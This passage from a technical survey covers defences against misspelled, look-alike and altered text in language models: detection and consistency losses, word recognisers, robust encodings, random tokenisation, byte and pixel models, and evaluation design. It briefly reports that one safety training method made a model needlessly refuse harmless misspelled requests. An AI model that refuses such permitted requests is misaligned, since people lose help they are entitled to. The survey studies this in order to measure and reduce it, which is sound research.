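Another test casts doubt on whether the RoBERTa version of CLINE owes its gains to a better arrangement of sentence vectors. Wang and colleagues changed one word in each of 9,626 film-review sentences to make a synonym copy and an antonym copy, then compared the average of each sentence's token vectors. The original was closer to the synonym copy 42.5% of the time with RoBERTa and 42.8% with CLINE, both below the 50% expected by chance. When CLINE started from BERT instead, its training raised the figure from 45.2% to 59.2%. CLINE's training changed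 20% to 40% of tokens, and this mismatch with a test that changed one word may have contributed to the RoBERTa version's low score.

### MELD: attack labels and a clean teacher

MELD detects AI-generated text, including text altered to avoid detection. It uses an encoder with about 400 million parameters and four heads. The main head predicts whether a person or an AI wrote the text. The other three predict which family of models wrote it, what kind of attack altered it and what kind of source it came from. Only RAID, a benchmark that supplies 28% of the training mixture, has attack labels.

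The consistency loss uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher:

1. With a probability of 0.5, a program alters the text, for example with typos, look-alike characters or synonyms.
2. The student reads the result, while the teacher reads the text without this alteration.
3. A KL loss trains the student's main prediction to match the teacher's, with no gradient through the teacher.
4. After each step, the teacher's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the student's.

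Li and colleagues convert the teacher's scores into probabilities at a temperature of 0.04 and the student's at 0.10. If both models score "AI" 0.1 higher than "human", the teacher's probability for "AI" is 0.92 and the student's is 0.73. The loss therefore pushes the student towards a larger score difference even when the two models' scores agree. This helps prevent uninformative predictions, but it also means the loss doesn't measure consistency alone.

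The consistency loss acts only on the main prediction, so the shared state can keep information about the attack. However, the attack labels do not change when the program adds further alterations, so a RAID text altered with synonyms is still labeled "synonyms" after the program adds typos. Li and colleagues justify this by describing the added edits as light surface changes, but keeping the labels fixed trains the attack head to ignore some of the edits that a manipulation detector should report.

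On RAID's public leaderboard in May 2026, MELD caught 99.2% of AI texts with attacks included and 99.4% without them, at a 1% false positive rate. The next-best open detector caught 88.2% and 98.2%. To test each part of the training, Li and colleagues removed one at a time and measured the share of AI texts caught at the same false positive rate:

| Version | HC3 | TuringBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full MELD | 98.5 | 16.0 |
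| Without the consistency loss | 96.5 | 9.2 |
| Without the three extra heads | 93.2 | 2.9 |
| Fixed weights instead of learned ones | 95.8 | 1.2 |

The consistency loss and the extra heads both helped, but the experiment removed all three heads together, so it cannot show how much the attack head contributed. On DetectRL, which includes attacked text, full MELD caught only 0.1 percentage points more than the version without extra heads, with a 95% interval from −3.9 to +2.7.

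Training data also explain much of MELD's advantage. An older detector, RoBERTa-ChatGPT, caught 3.2% of texts by four recent models at a 5% false positive rate. Retrained on MELD's data but keeping its original single objective, it caught 99.7%, compared with nearly 100% for MELD. The retrained detector slightly outperformed MELD on DetectRL, with 95.2% against 93.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that MELD's advantage comes mainly from their objective, but these figures support that conclusion only on some benchmarks.

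A later version of *MELD* gives more direct evidence that the two kinds of training can be combined. It is trained to predict how an AI produced a text, for example by polishing, paraphrasing or summarising, and to give consistent outputs across formats. Removing the consistency loss raised false positives in the worst format from 3 to 16 of 186 documents (1.6% to 8.6%). Accuracy in identifying how the AI produced the text was 95.6% with the loss and 95.1% without it. The two losses did not conflict here because the model had to ignore changes in formatting but recognise rewriting.

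CLINE and MELD both study encoders. Neither tests what happens when a model that writes text has to recognise a misspelling and also respond as if the word were spelled correctly.

### How training on corrupted text can create two modes

A generative model can learn to recognise corruption without detection labels. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on strings from artificial grammars. The strings were often hundreds of symbols long but used only a few distinct symbols, and they followed rules that could link symbols far apart.

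In a test of robustness, each of the first 50 symbols in a string had a 15% chance of being replaced. The model had to write a continuation that would be grammatical after the original opening. Models trained on clean strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Training on corrupted strings raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of corruption. These results used a low temperature, which makes the model favour its most probable next symbol. Corrupting a tenth of the training strings was enough for a large improvement.

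When Allen-Zhu and Li sampled from the unadjusted probabilities instead, the models usually continued a correct opening correctly but always made mistakes after a corrupted one. Without an opening, they produced faulty strings about as often as the training data contained them. The models could behave differently after the two kinds of opening only if their internal states differed, so training on the next-token loss had taught them to recognise corruption.

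Temperature has a large effect because small probabilities of error accumulate. Suppose the grammar allows only one of three symbols at each position, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives that symbol a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. The chance of writing 200 correct symbols in a row is then less than one in a billion. At a temperature of 0.2, the odds of the correct symbol against each alternative rise from 18 to 18⁵, and the chance of 200 correct symbols exceeds 99.9%.

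The model's tendency to make more mistakes after a corrupted opening conflicts with consistency training, which aims for the same continuation after clean and corrupted openings. In the training data, corrupted openings came before corrupted continuations, so the next-token loss rewarded the model for writing more mistakes. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that further instruction training may be needed to keep a model in its correct mode.

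A developer could also pair altered openings with clean continuations and calculate the next-token loss only on the continuations. This would train the model to read text with errors without training it to write them. But it would also do less to train the model to distinguish corrupted text from clean text, so reliable detection would probably still need a separate loss.

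## Simpler defences and character-aware models

A developer can also change the model's input without changing the training losses. A program can clean the text first, the tokeniser can vary how it splits words during training, or the model can read characters, bytes or images instead of tokens. An extra loss is worth adding only if it gives higher accuracy on altered text than these methods, lowers accuracy on clean text by less, or lets the model report changes that they miss.

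### Cleaning up characters

Unicode normalisation replaces different encodings of a character with one standard form. An "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and normalisation makes the two identical. A stronger form called NFKC also converts variants such as full-width letters into ordinary ones. But it doesn't change a Cyrillic "а", because Unicode defines it as a different letter from the Latin "a", and it doesn't remove zero-width spaces. Handling those takes a table of look-alikes and a rule that deletes invisible characters.

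NFKC leaves plain English letters, digits and basic punctuation unchanged, so it cannot lower accuracy on text that contains nothing else. But it turns "x²" into "x2". Replacing look-alike characters from a table can corrupt real Russian words, and removing invisible characters can corrupt Persian words that are spelled with one. It is safer to replace look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. None of these defences corrects a misspelling like "musuem", because its letters are all ordinary.

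### Recognising the intended word

To correct misspellings, a program must guess the intended words. An ordinary spelling corrector is the easiest choice, but in the DISP tests on long reviews, one changed far more correct words than altered ones. Pruthi and colleagues built a word recogniser that runs before the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" get the same representation. A small recurrent network reads these representations in both directions and predicts the intended words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Training requires only ordinary text that a program has misspelled, with no task labels.

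About 5% of the words in the test reviews never appeared in the training reviews. When the recogniser finds no match, the system can leave the word unchanged, try a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replace the word with the neutral word "a". The table shows the accuracy of a BERT film-review classifier when an attacker chooses one or two character edits per sentence. The last column shows the share of words that the corrector or recogniser got wrong in a separate test with edits in most words.

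| Defence | Clean | One edit | Two edits | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 | |
| Spelling corrector | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 11.2 |
| Recogniser, pass through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 10.2 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 6.9 |
| Recogniser, substitute "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 10.6 |

Training on successful attacks barely helped, possibly because a review's label provides little information about which word a misspelling stands for, whereas the recogniser learns this directly.

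The most accurate recogniser was not the most robust. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity, which is the number of distinct classifier inputs an attacker can produce, divided by the number of edits tried. For classifiers that read word pieces or characters, sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser passed unknown words through, 14.7% when it sent them to the second recogniser and 11.3% when it replaced them with "a". Substituting "a" loses the word but gives the attacker fewer inputs to choose from.

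Against swaps alone, the version with "a" scored 88.3%, the same as its accuracy on clean text, because swapping letters inside a word leaves the recogniser's input unchanged. The test allowed edits only inside words of at least four letters, and the protection depends on that rule because swapping a word's first two letters would change the input.

The defence lowered accuracy by two points on clean reviews. On a paraphrase task, accuracy fell by five points, from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the system replaced correctly spelled names, though the test had only 200 examples, so the drop represents ten of them. Passing unknown words through unchanged avoided this loss and still kept accuracy at 81.5% under two edits, compared with 31.0% for the undefended model.

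### Many spellings, one code

The recogniser can still choose a wrong word, and an attacker can search for edits that cause this. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) instead gives easily confused words the same code, so the system doesn't have to choose between them. The attacker in that paper can make one edit inside every word, which gives "the movie was miserable" more than 431 million possible versions and an average review sentence about 10^97.

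The encoding works as follows:

1. A program takes 100,000 common words and links any two that share a possible typo. "Aet" could come from "at" or "abet", so it links those two.
2. It divides the linked words into groups. The code for each group is its most frequent word.
3. A typo receives the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. A string that matches nothing becomes a mask symbol.
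4. BERT trains on the encoded text, and the same program encodes every later input.

Putting all linked words in one group, including those linked only through other words, gives every typo the same code as its original. But the model then can't distinguish "at" from "about", which are connected through "abet". Jones and colleagues balance the two aims by maximising:

Φ = γ·Fid + (1 − γ)·Stab

Stab = −Σ_w ρ(w)·|B(w)|

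Fid = −Σ_w ρ(w)·‖v_w − μ_w‖²

Here ρ(w) is the frequency of word w, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that its permitted versions can receive. The vector v_w has a 1 in the position for w and zeros elsewhere, and μ_w is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the word's group. Merging two words with frequencies ρ_1 and ρ_2 lowers Fid by 2ρ_1ρ_2/(ρ_1 + ρ_2), which is at most twice the frequency of the rarer word. Merging "abet" with "at" therefore lowers Fid only slightly because "abet" is rare, while merging "about" with "at" lowers it much more. The main experiments use γ = 0.3.

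The groups also make an exact test possible. For 66% of the film-review sentences, every permitted version has the same encoding, and most of the others have only a few. A program can run the classifier on all of them and find the true worst case. Without the encoding there are too many versions to check, so the other systems face only a search that tries a small sample. The table shows average accuracy over six language-understanding tasks:

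| System | Clean | Under search attack | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | unknown |
| BERT trained on misspelled copies | 83.1 | 12.2 | unknown |
| Word recogniser with "a" | 78.2 | 35.3 | unknown |
| Robust encodings, all linked words grouped | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Robust encodings, balanced groups | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The 71.3% is guaranteed for these test sets and this kind of edit, while the recogniser's 35.3% is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. Under the same search attack, the gap between the two methods is 38 points.

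The price is 10.1 points of clean accuracy. It ranges from 3.9 points for recognising paraphrases to 15.5 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. If q is the share of inputs under attack, balanced encodings beat an undefended BERT on average when:

q·(73.4 − 6.6) > (1 − q)·(86.2 − 76.1)

This holds when q is above about 13%. A spam filter could plausibly reach that level, but a writing assistant would not. An extra training loss that lowered clean accuracy by only a point or two would therefore be better for most uses, even if it resisted attacks much less well.

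### Varying the splits during training

A misspelling changes both the letters and how the tokeniser splits them. Random tokenisation trains the model to handle only the second change. It keeps the text the same but splits it differently, for example into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" instead of the single token "revolution".

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, start from StochasTok, which picks a token at random, splits it into two shorter tokens from the vocabulary, and repeats this until the number of splits reaches a chosen share of the original token count. StochasTok cannot split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. It also produces some of the possible splits more often than others. Steger and colleagues therefore add two methods. StochasTok-Uni first sets how many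 times to split each token, then chooses evenly among the possible ways to do so, while Uniform-K chooses evenly among the splits of the whole text.

They fine-tuned Llama-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, on questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in "o". Each model then answered questions with standard splits and with random ones:

| Splits used in fine-tuning | Extra splits | Accuracy, standard splits | Change with random splits |
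|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 0% | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 10% | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 10% | 94.8 | −8.8 |
| Uniform-K | 10% | 93.8 | −4.8 |
| StochasTok | 50% | 94.8 | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 50% | 96.2 | −0.6 |

Training on random splits removed almost all of the 29.8-point drop without a clear loss on standard splits, and it adds no computation at inference. When an attacker searched for the most damaging splits, the model trained only on standard splits fell to 6.1%, while a model trained with Uniform-K fell to 69.6%. The attacker must be able to feed tokens directly to the model, because the tokeniser chooses the splits when someone submits text.

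A theoretical argument in the same paper bounds how far a one-layer model's output can move when k tokens change. The bound grows with √k and with the size of the model's weights. The bound alone does not show that random splits improve robustness, but Steger and colleagues also found that different splits of a word lay closer together in models trained on random splits.

These experiments never change a letter, so they do not show how much random tokenisation helps with typos. A model that has learned to read "museum" in pieces may cope better when the typo "musuem" is split into "mus", "ue" and "m", but it still has to work out that two letters are in the wrong order. The clean-accuracy result is also narrow, because the fine-tuned models answered spelling questions, and seeing words in smaller pieces could help directly with those.

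### What large models tolerate without special training

Ordinary models already handle unusual splits fairly well. Steger and colleagues gave a frozen Llama-8b ten solved examples and then a question with random splits. On six tests of science and everyday knowledge, its accuracy fell by an average of about 5.5 points. It fell by 13.6 points on the questions about letters, which depend more on the exact tokens. Splitting the solved examples at random with Uniform-K recovered about 1.8 of the 5.5 points, but lowered accuracy on questions with standard splits by an average of 0.4 points.

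Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, studied when this tolerance appears by following OLMo-2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, through its training. At each checkpoint, they measured how far random splits moved the model's internal state at the end of a programming prompt. This displacement shrank during pretraining in most layers but did not disappear. Typos instead of unusual splits produced a similar pattern. The displacement grew in the final layer, which differs from the layer below only by a normalisation step, so some of the growth may come from rescaling.

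The model also became better at solving programming problems with unusual splits. Its average failure rate fell early in pretraining and again, more sharply, when it learned to follow instructions. The failure rate with standard splits fell at the same times, so better programming ability may explain much of the improvement. Jain and colleagues' main score, pass@retok(k), counts a problem as solved if the model succeeds with at least one of k random splits. This is useful for finding solutions, but a robustness test would measure whether the model succeeds with all of them.

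Fine-tuning helped OLMo-2 with unusual splits, but Llama-1b handled them badly after fine-tuning on standard splits. This may be because OLMo-2 was fine-tuned on a broad collection of instructions, and Llama-1b on 10,000 short questions built from about a thousand common words. A developer who adapts a model to a narrow task therefore has more reason to add random splits or misspelled examples than one who uses a general chat model unchanged.

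Models tolerate misspellings less completely, as Zhao and colleagues' tests of Qwen models showed. All of these models are open and much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which probably tolerate more. The less an untreated model's performance drops on manipulated text, the less a consistency loss can improve it, so the benefit needs to be measured on the model that will be trained with the loss.

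### Models that read bytes

Models that read characters or bytes (the numbers a computer uses to store characters) do not need a tokeniser. This helped against random noise in tests by Tao and colleagues, but it does not necessarily help against an attacker. When Pruthi and colleagues let an attacker choose one edit, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 32.6% for a classifier that read only characters, and from 79.2% to 58.6% for one that read whole words.

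Byte sequences are also several times longer than token sequences, which makes large models expensive. Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, reduce this cost with three networks:

1. A small encoder reads the bytes of one word, with words separated at spaces, and produces a single vector.
2. A large left-to-right network, the backbone, processes the sequence of word vectors and predicts a vector for the next word.
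3. A small decoder turns that vector into bytes, one at a time.

CharBERT also reads characters, but it keeps its tokeniser. Here, the only fixed rule is where words end. If S is the number of bytes in a text, S_W the number of words, and P_b and P_c the parameters in the backbone and in each small network, the computing cost is roughly proportional to:

S_W·P_b + 2(S + S_W)·P_c

The training text had about 0.69 words per token. In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the two small networks together used about as much compute as the output layer of an ordinary model. The backbone could therefore be about 45% larger for the same total compute, though it would take more memory to store.

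Neitemeier and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 1.2 trillion bytes of English. They report that, with the same data and computing budget, the new models matched models with tokenisers on ordinary tasks and were significantly more robust to altered input. This is much better evidence for the architecture than a comparison between finished models from different developers, which can differ in both data and budget.

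This design would also simplify the two extra losses. Unless an edit adds or removes spaces, the original word and its altered form, such as "museum" and "musuem", each occupy one position in the backbone. The detector therefore needs only one label per word, and the consistency loss can compare the two states directly.

### Models that read pixels

A pixel-based model receives text as an image. A program draws the text and cuts the image into small patches, and the model learns by reconstructing hidden patches. A typo leaves most patches unchanged.

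Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, compared PIXEL-base with BERT and other text encoders, all with 12 layers. They fine-tuned each on 24,000 clean examples and tested it with the human-like typo simulator of Zhao and colleagues, at rates from 5% to 40%. The tasks were judging film reviews (SST-2) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

| Model | SST-2, clean | SST-2, 20% | SST-2, 40% | MNLI, clean | MNLI, 20% | MNLI, 40% |
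|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.3 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 76.2 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa | 93.9 | 89.0 | 86.1 | 83.2 | 72.8 | 67.2 |
| PIXEL-base | 85.5 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 62.2 | 60.5 | 57.8 |

At the 40% rate, typos made BERT's inputs almost 30% longer on average, while PIXEL-base's shrank by about 1%. PIXEL-base also lost much less accuracy. Its loss on MNLI was small partly because it started closer to the accuracy of guessing among three answers, about 33%. Even as a share of its advantage over guessing, PIXEL-base's loss was much smaller, at 15% compared with 42% for BERT.

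PIXEL-base was more accurate than BERT only on film reviews at the 40% rate, and RoBERTa was more accurate than PIXEL-base at every rate on both tasks. A developer who mainly wants accuracy would do better with RoBERTa than with PIXEL-base, even for very messy text.

PIXEL-base was also difficult to fine-tune. On MNLI, nine of ten training runs succeeded at one learning rate, but none did when Tang and colleagues raised the rate by a quarter. All 60 BERT runs succeeded, across six learning rates. In a separate comparison with longer training, the successful PIXEL-base runs needed a median of 21 passes through the data to reach their best score, compared with 3 for BERT. The study covers only encoders, so it does not show whether a pixel-based model that generates text would be as robust.

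### Which need each defence meets

All of these methods aim to keep a model's answer the same when its input text has been altered. Some clean the text first, which also makes it possible to record the changes by comparing the text before and after cleaning.

| Defence | Alterations it helps with | Can it report them? |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode normalisation and character rules | Invisible and look-alike characters | Yes, exactly, though some are legitimate |
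| Spelling corrector or word recogniser | Misspellings | Yes, but it also marks unfamiliar names |
| Robust encodings | Up to one edit inside each word | Poorly, because the code also replaces many correct words |
| Random tokenisation | Unusual splits of unchanged text | No |
| Byte or pixel model | Misspellings | Only with an added detector |
| Ordinary large model | Some unusual splits and typos | Only with an added detector or a request to look for them |

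A developer can detect and remove hidden characters without training a model. A flag from a spelling corrector is weaker evidence of manipulation, because accidental typos also trigger it.

Normalisation and spelling checks miss correctly spelled replacements, such as "opened" in "The pilot opened the plane". A model that reads bytes or pixels would read "opened" accurately, but that alone would not reveal that the word had been replaced. Replaced token detection trains a model to detect such replacements.

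## Testing robustness and ordinary performance

A developer who adds detection and consistency losses to a language model's training needs to know whether each loss helps, how much it hurts performance on ordinary text, and whether the two interfere. Comparing the model before and after can't separate these effects, because the new version has usually also trained for longer and on altered text that wasn't in the old version's training data.

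### Four matched models

The basic experiment compares four models: one with neither extra loss, one with the detection loss, one with the consistency loss and one with both. All four have the same number of parameters and train on the same texts for the same number of steps. The model with neither extra loss should train on the altered texts too, because training on labelled misspellings alone gave most of the benefit in several consistency experiments. Comparing this model with a fifth, trained only on clean text, shows the effect of the altered text itself.

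If S is a model's score, the interaction between the losses is:

I = S_both − S_detect − S_consistency + S_neither

Suppose robust accuracy is 70% with neither loss, 72% with detection alone, 78% with consistency alone and 77% with both. The model with both losses beats the baseline by seven points, but I is −3, and the model with only the consistency loss is one point better. Comparing only the baseline and the model with both losses would not show this.

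Training also depends on random choices, such as the order of the texts, so each model needs several runs with different random seeds. With n runs per model and a standard deviation of σ in scores between runs, the standard error is σ√(2/n) for the difference between two models and 2σ/√n for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the difference therefore takes twice as many runs per model.

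A consistency loss requires a second pass through the model for each text, so it uses more computation than a baseline trained for the same number of steps. A developer with a fixed budget should also test a baseline that uses the same computing time.

Each model needs its own search for a good learning rate, with the same number of trials. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar protocol to compare optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. It kept the architecture, data and training budget fixed, searched the same range of learning rates for each optimiser, and chose the rate that gave the best predictions on clean validation text. The CLINE experiments used a test set for this choice instead.

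### What to measure

| Measure | Test material | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Unaltered task questions | Loss of ordinary ability |
| Language-modelling loss | Unaltered text from outside the training set | Worse text prediction that the task questions miss |
| Robust accuracy | Altered task questions, by kind and amount of alteration | Wrong answers to altered text |
| Detection precision and recall | Clean and altered text, at a realistic ratio | False alarms and missed alterations |
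| Wrongful refusals | Harmless requests, with and without misspellings | Apparent safety that comes from refusing too much |

Evaluations should report both clean and robust accuracy, because the drop between them can mislead on its own. Moradi and Samwald tested language models on classifying questions by the type of answer they require. One character-level change per question lowered RoBERTa's score by an average of 17.1 points, and that of ELMo, an older model that takes characters as input, by only 8.8. But RoBERTa started at 93.1 and ELMo at 84.8, so both averaged about 76 on altered questions.

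Language-modelling loss can also be expressed as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A 0.05 increase in loss raises perplexity by about 5%. This measure matters most for a model that writes text, since extra training could make its writing worse without changing its answers to multiple-choice questions.

To measure needless refusals, the developer can give each model the same harmless requests in clean and misspelled form. If a model refuses 2% of the clean requests and 9% of the misspelled ones, the misspellings raise its refusal rate by seven percentage points. Comparing these rates with the baseline's shows whether the extra losses made the problem worse. A test that used only attacks would have missed the needless refusals that BCT caused.

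### When manipulation is rare

Detector tests often contain similar numbers of clean and altered texts, but a deployed detector may meet very few altered ones. Let π be the share of texts that someone has manipulated, R the detector's recall and F its false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one text in 10,000 is manipulated, and the detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Among a million texts, it catches 95 of the 100 manipulated ones and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct.

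The same detector looks very different at other rates of manipulation:

| Share of texts manipulated | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

Better recall hardly helps, because even if the detector caught every manipulated text, only 1% of its flags would be correct at the lowest rate of manipulation. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one clean text in 10,500.

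Confirming a low false positive rate takes a large test. If a detector flags none of n clean texts, the 95% confidence interval for that rate extends up to about 3/n. Flagging none of 1,000 clean texts is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean texts with none flagged.

### How token errors add up

Small error rates per token add up over a text, as they did when ELECTRA flagged long reviews. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean tokens, and its errors are independent, 63% of clean 100-token texts will get at least one wrong flag. To lower this share to 1%, the detector would have to flag only about one clean token in 10,000. Acting only on texts with two or more flags would lower the share of clean texts affected to 26%, but it would also let through a text with a single altered token. Reports of a token-level detector's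 accuracy should therefore include its false positive rate for whole texts, at the lengths users send.

A detector's false flags are rarely independent. For example, it may wrongly flag an unfamiliar name all ten times the name appears in a text. In the extreme case, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean tokens would flag every token in 1% of clean texts and none in the rest. When false flags cluster, fewer users see them, but those users see more of them and are likely to be people whose spelling differs from that of the training text.

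### Honest unusual spelling

Second-language writers, dialect speakers and people with dyslexia may spell words in ways that a detector mistakenly flags as manipulation. The overall false positive rate can hide how often this happens to them. Suppose these writers produce 5% of clean texts, and the detector wrongly flags 10.5% of their texts but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is 1%, but the detector wrongly flags these writers' texts 21 times as often as other clean texts.

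ELECTRA often wrongly flags tweets, which suggests that writing style can greatly affect its false-positive rate. But the tweet results don't show how often it would wrongly flag text written by people with dyslexia or people writing in a second language.

Measuring this requires real, unaltered writing from each group, because random typos do not follow the same patterns as that writing. The developer can run the detector on each text and on a copy with standard spelling. If the detector flags only the original, the spelling caused the flag, while flags on both versions suggest that the topic or style did. Dialect needs more care, because a spelling such as the Scots "cannae" is not a mistake.

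The test should use the deployed system's cut-off and report refusals and wrong answers as well as flags. With 500 texts from a group and a false positive rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.6 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a large disparity between groups, but not a difference of one point.

Consistency training could help these writers if it leads the model to answer them as it answers people who use standard spelling. But it can also erase differences in meaning. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly, so a training pair that treats it as a faulty version of "he is working" would teach the model to misread it.

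### Changes that alter the meaning

A robustness test assumes that the correct answer stays the same after the text is altered, or that someone has updated it. Moradi and Samwald checked this by showing 20 people original texts with their altered versions. For character changes, repeated words and changes to verb forms, 94% of the altered texts were understandable and kept their meaning. For deleted words, synonyms, added or removed negations and reordered words, only 39% still made sense and fitted the original label. Another 12% needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense.

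If a test kept the original labels for that second group, it would penalise a model for correctly detecting a change in meaning, and about half its questions would have no right answer. Moradi and Samwald therefore checked the texts with deletions, synonyms and negations by hand, correcting or removing them until they had 200 for each dataset. This took about a minute per text. They did not check the reordered texts in this way, so the low scores on those may be partly due to texts that had become meaningless.

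With corrected labels, negation tests whether a model changes its answer when it should. RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.0% to 83.9%, but its score on sorting questions fell only from 93.1 to 90.3. This difference is expected because "not" often reverses an opinion but seldom changes the type of answer a question asks for.

A developer testing a consistency loss should include edits that change the correct answer, such as adding "not", and report how often the model answers both the original and the altered version correctly, as in the CLINE experiments. Scoring only whether the two answers agree would reward a model that ignored the word "not".

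### Unfamiliar alterations

Real misspellings are a good alteration to hold out of training. In Moradi and Samwald's question-classification test, random character changes lowered BERT's score from 90.4 to between 76 and 79, while common misspellings from a Wikipedia list lowered it to 58.4. The listed words may matter more to the questions than randomly chosen ones do. Familiarity with the random changes does not explain the gap, because none of the models had trained on altered text. Testing with random changes alone would have overstated BERT's robustness to common misspellings.

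Training against one attack can make another more successful. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on film reviews that an attack called A2T had altered. On IMDb reviews, this lowered A2T's success rate from 59.5% to 51.1%, but the success rate of TextFooler, another attack that replaces words, rose from 80.6% to 86.5%.

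### Robustness or generalisation: a comparison from 2022

The same study compared three ways of training BERT to rate reviews as positive or negative:

- **Data augmentation** adds reworded texts before training starts, for example by translating each review into another language and back.
- **Input-space training** repeatedly attacks the model during training and adds the altered texts that the attack finds.
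- **Embedding-space training** changes the word vectors instead of the text, as FreeLB does.

Altinisik and colleagues tested two methods that change the input's embedding vectors in three small steps, each in the direction that harms the model most. PGD-AT then trains the model to give the correct label despite the change. LDS is a consistency loss that penalises the difference between the model's predictions for the original and changed vectors.

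The table shows results for models trained on IMDb reviews. Attack success is an average over four word-replacement attacks. Yelp reviews, which cover businesses rather than films, test whether the models generalise to a new kind of text.

| Training | Attack success | Accuracy, IMDb | Accuracy, Yelp | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 93.5% | 91.2% | 79 |
| Augmentation, back-translation | 41.6% | 93.4% | 91.5% | 211 |
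| Input space, A2T | 59.5% | 92.6% | 90.0% | 1,601 |
| Input space, BERT-Attack | 52.6% | 92.6% | 90.0% | 1,495 |
| Embedding space, LDS | 71.4% | 93.2% | 92.1% | 163 |
| Embedding space, PGD-AT | 66.2% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 158 |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that input-space training gives the best robustness and embedding-space training the best generalisation. The conclusion about generalisation fits PGD-AT well, since it had the highest accuracy on both sets of reviews. The conclusion about robustness is less clear, because back-translation resisted attacks best on IMDb, with almost no loss of accuracy. They attribute this to the length of IMDb reviews, which makes it easier to produce varied translations. On the other set, which contains shorter film reviews, back-translation and the input-space methods were about equally robust, with average attack success of 56% to 57%, compared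 with 62% for ordinary training.

LDS generalized less well than PGD-AT to a different dataset, which matters for consistency losses. After training on the shorter reviews, the LDS model scored 81.8% on Yelp, compared with 88.2% for PGD-AT and 87.1% for ordinary training. On the shorter reviews, it scored 86.5%, slightly above the 85.3% for ordinary training, so testing only on those reviews would not have revealed the problem.

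The results come from a small BERT model, one task and attacks that replace words, so they are a poor guide to how a generative model would handle misspellings. A matched comparison should also consider computation, because input-space training on IMDb took about 19 times as long as ordinary training. That extra time could have been used to train a larger model or to train on much more data.

### FineWeb10B-C: a fixed typo test

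A newer test, FineWeb10B-C, measures how typos affect generative models. Ruan and colleagues built it by applying the four usual character edits to a collection of web text, each at five levels of severity. They edit the text before tokenisation and use the same altered files for every model.

The test compared models trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, and with Muon, a newer one that balances each weight update across different directions. The figures are perplexities averaged over the five levels, and lower is better. The smaller model has 124 million parameters and the larger has 354 million.

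| Model and optimiser | Added | Dropped | Neighbouring key | Swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, Adam | 41.1 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 39.7 |
| Smaller, Muon | 39.2 | 36.3 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| Larger, Adam | 34.9 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 33.7 | 33.6 |
| Larger, Muon | 33.1 | 30.4 | 32.3 | 31.9 | 31.9 |

For the smaller model, the average difference of 1.8 is large compared with the variation of about 0.2 between the three runs with each optimiser. The larger models had only one run each. Muon did better with every kind of typo, but this alone does not show that it made the models more robust, because a model that predicts clean text better will often predict misspelled text better too.

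Comparing each model's perplexity on altered text with its perplexity on clean text would separate robustness from ordinary performance. If altering the text raised one model's perplexity from 20 to 38 and another's from 22 to 40, the first would still have the lower perplexity on altered text. But the second would be slightly more robust, because its loss would have risen by 0.60, compared with 0.64 for the first.

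Perplexity on misspelled text also depends on how well the model predicts the misspellings themselves. A model that understands "musuem" perfectly may still correctly give it a low probability. To test whether the model can understand text despite a typo, a developer should measure the loss only on the unaltered words that follow it.

A fixed benchmark makes comparisons repeatable, which suits the four-model experiment. Its typos are random, so the score does not measure the worst case and provides little evidence of robustness to adversaries. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they distinguish the benchmark from an attack that adapts to each model. Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it.

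### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

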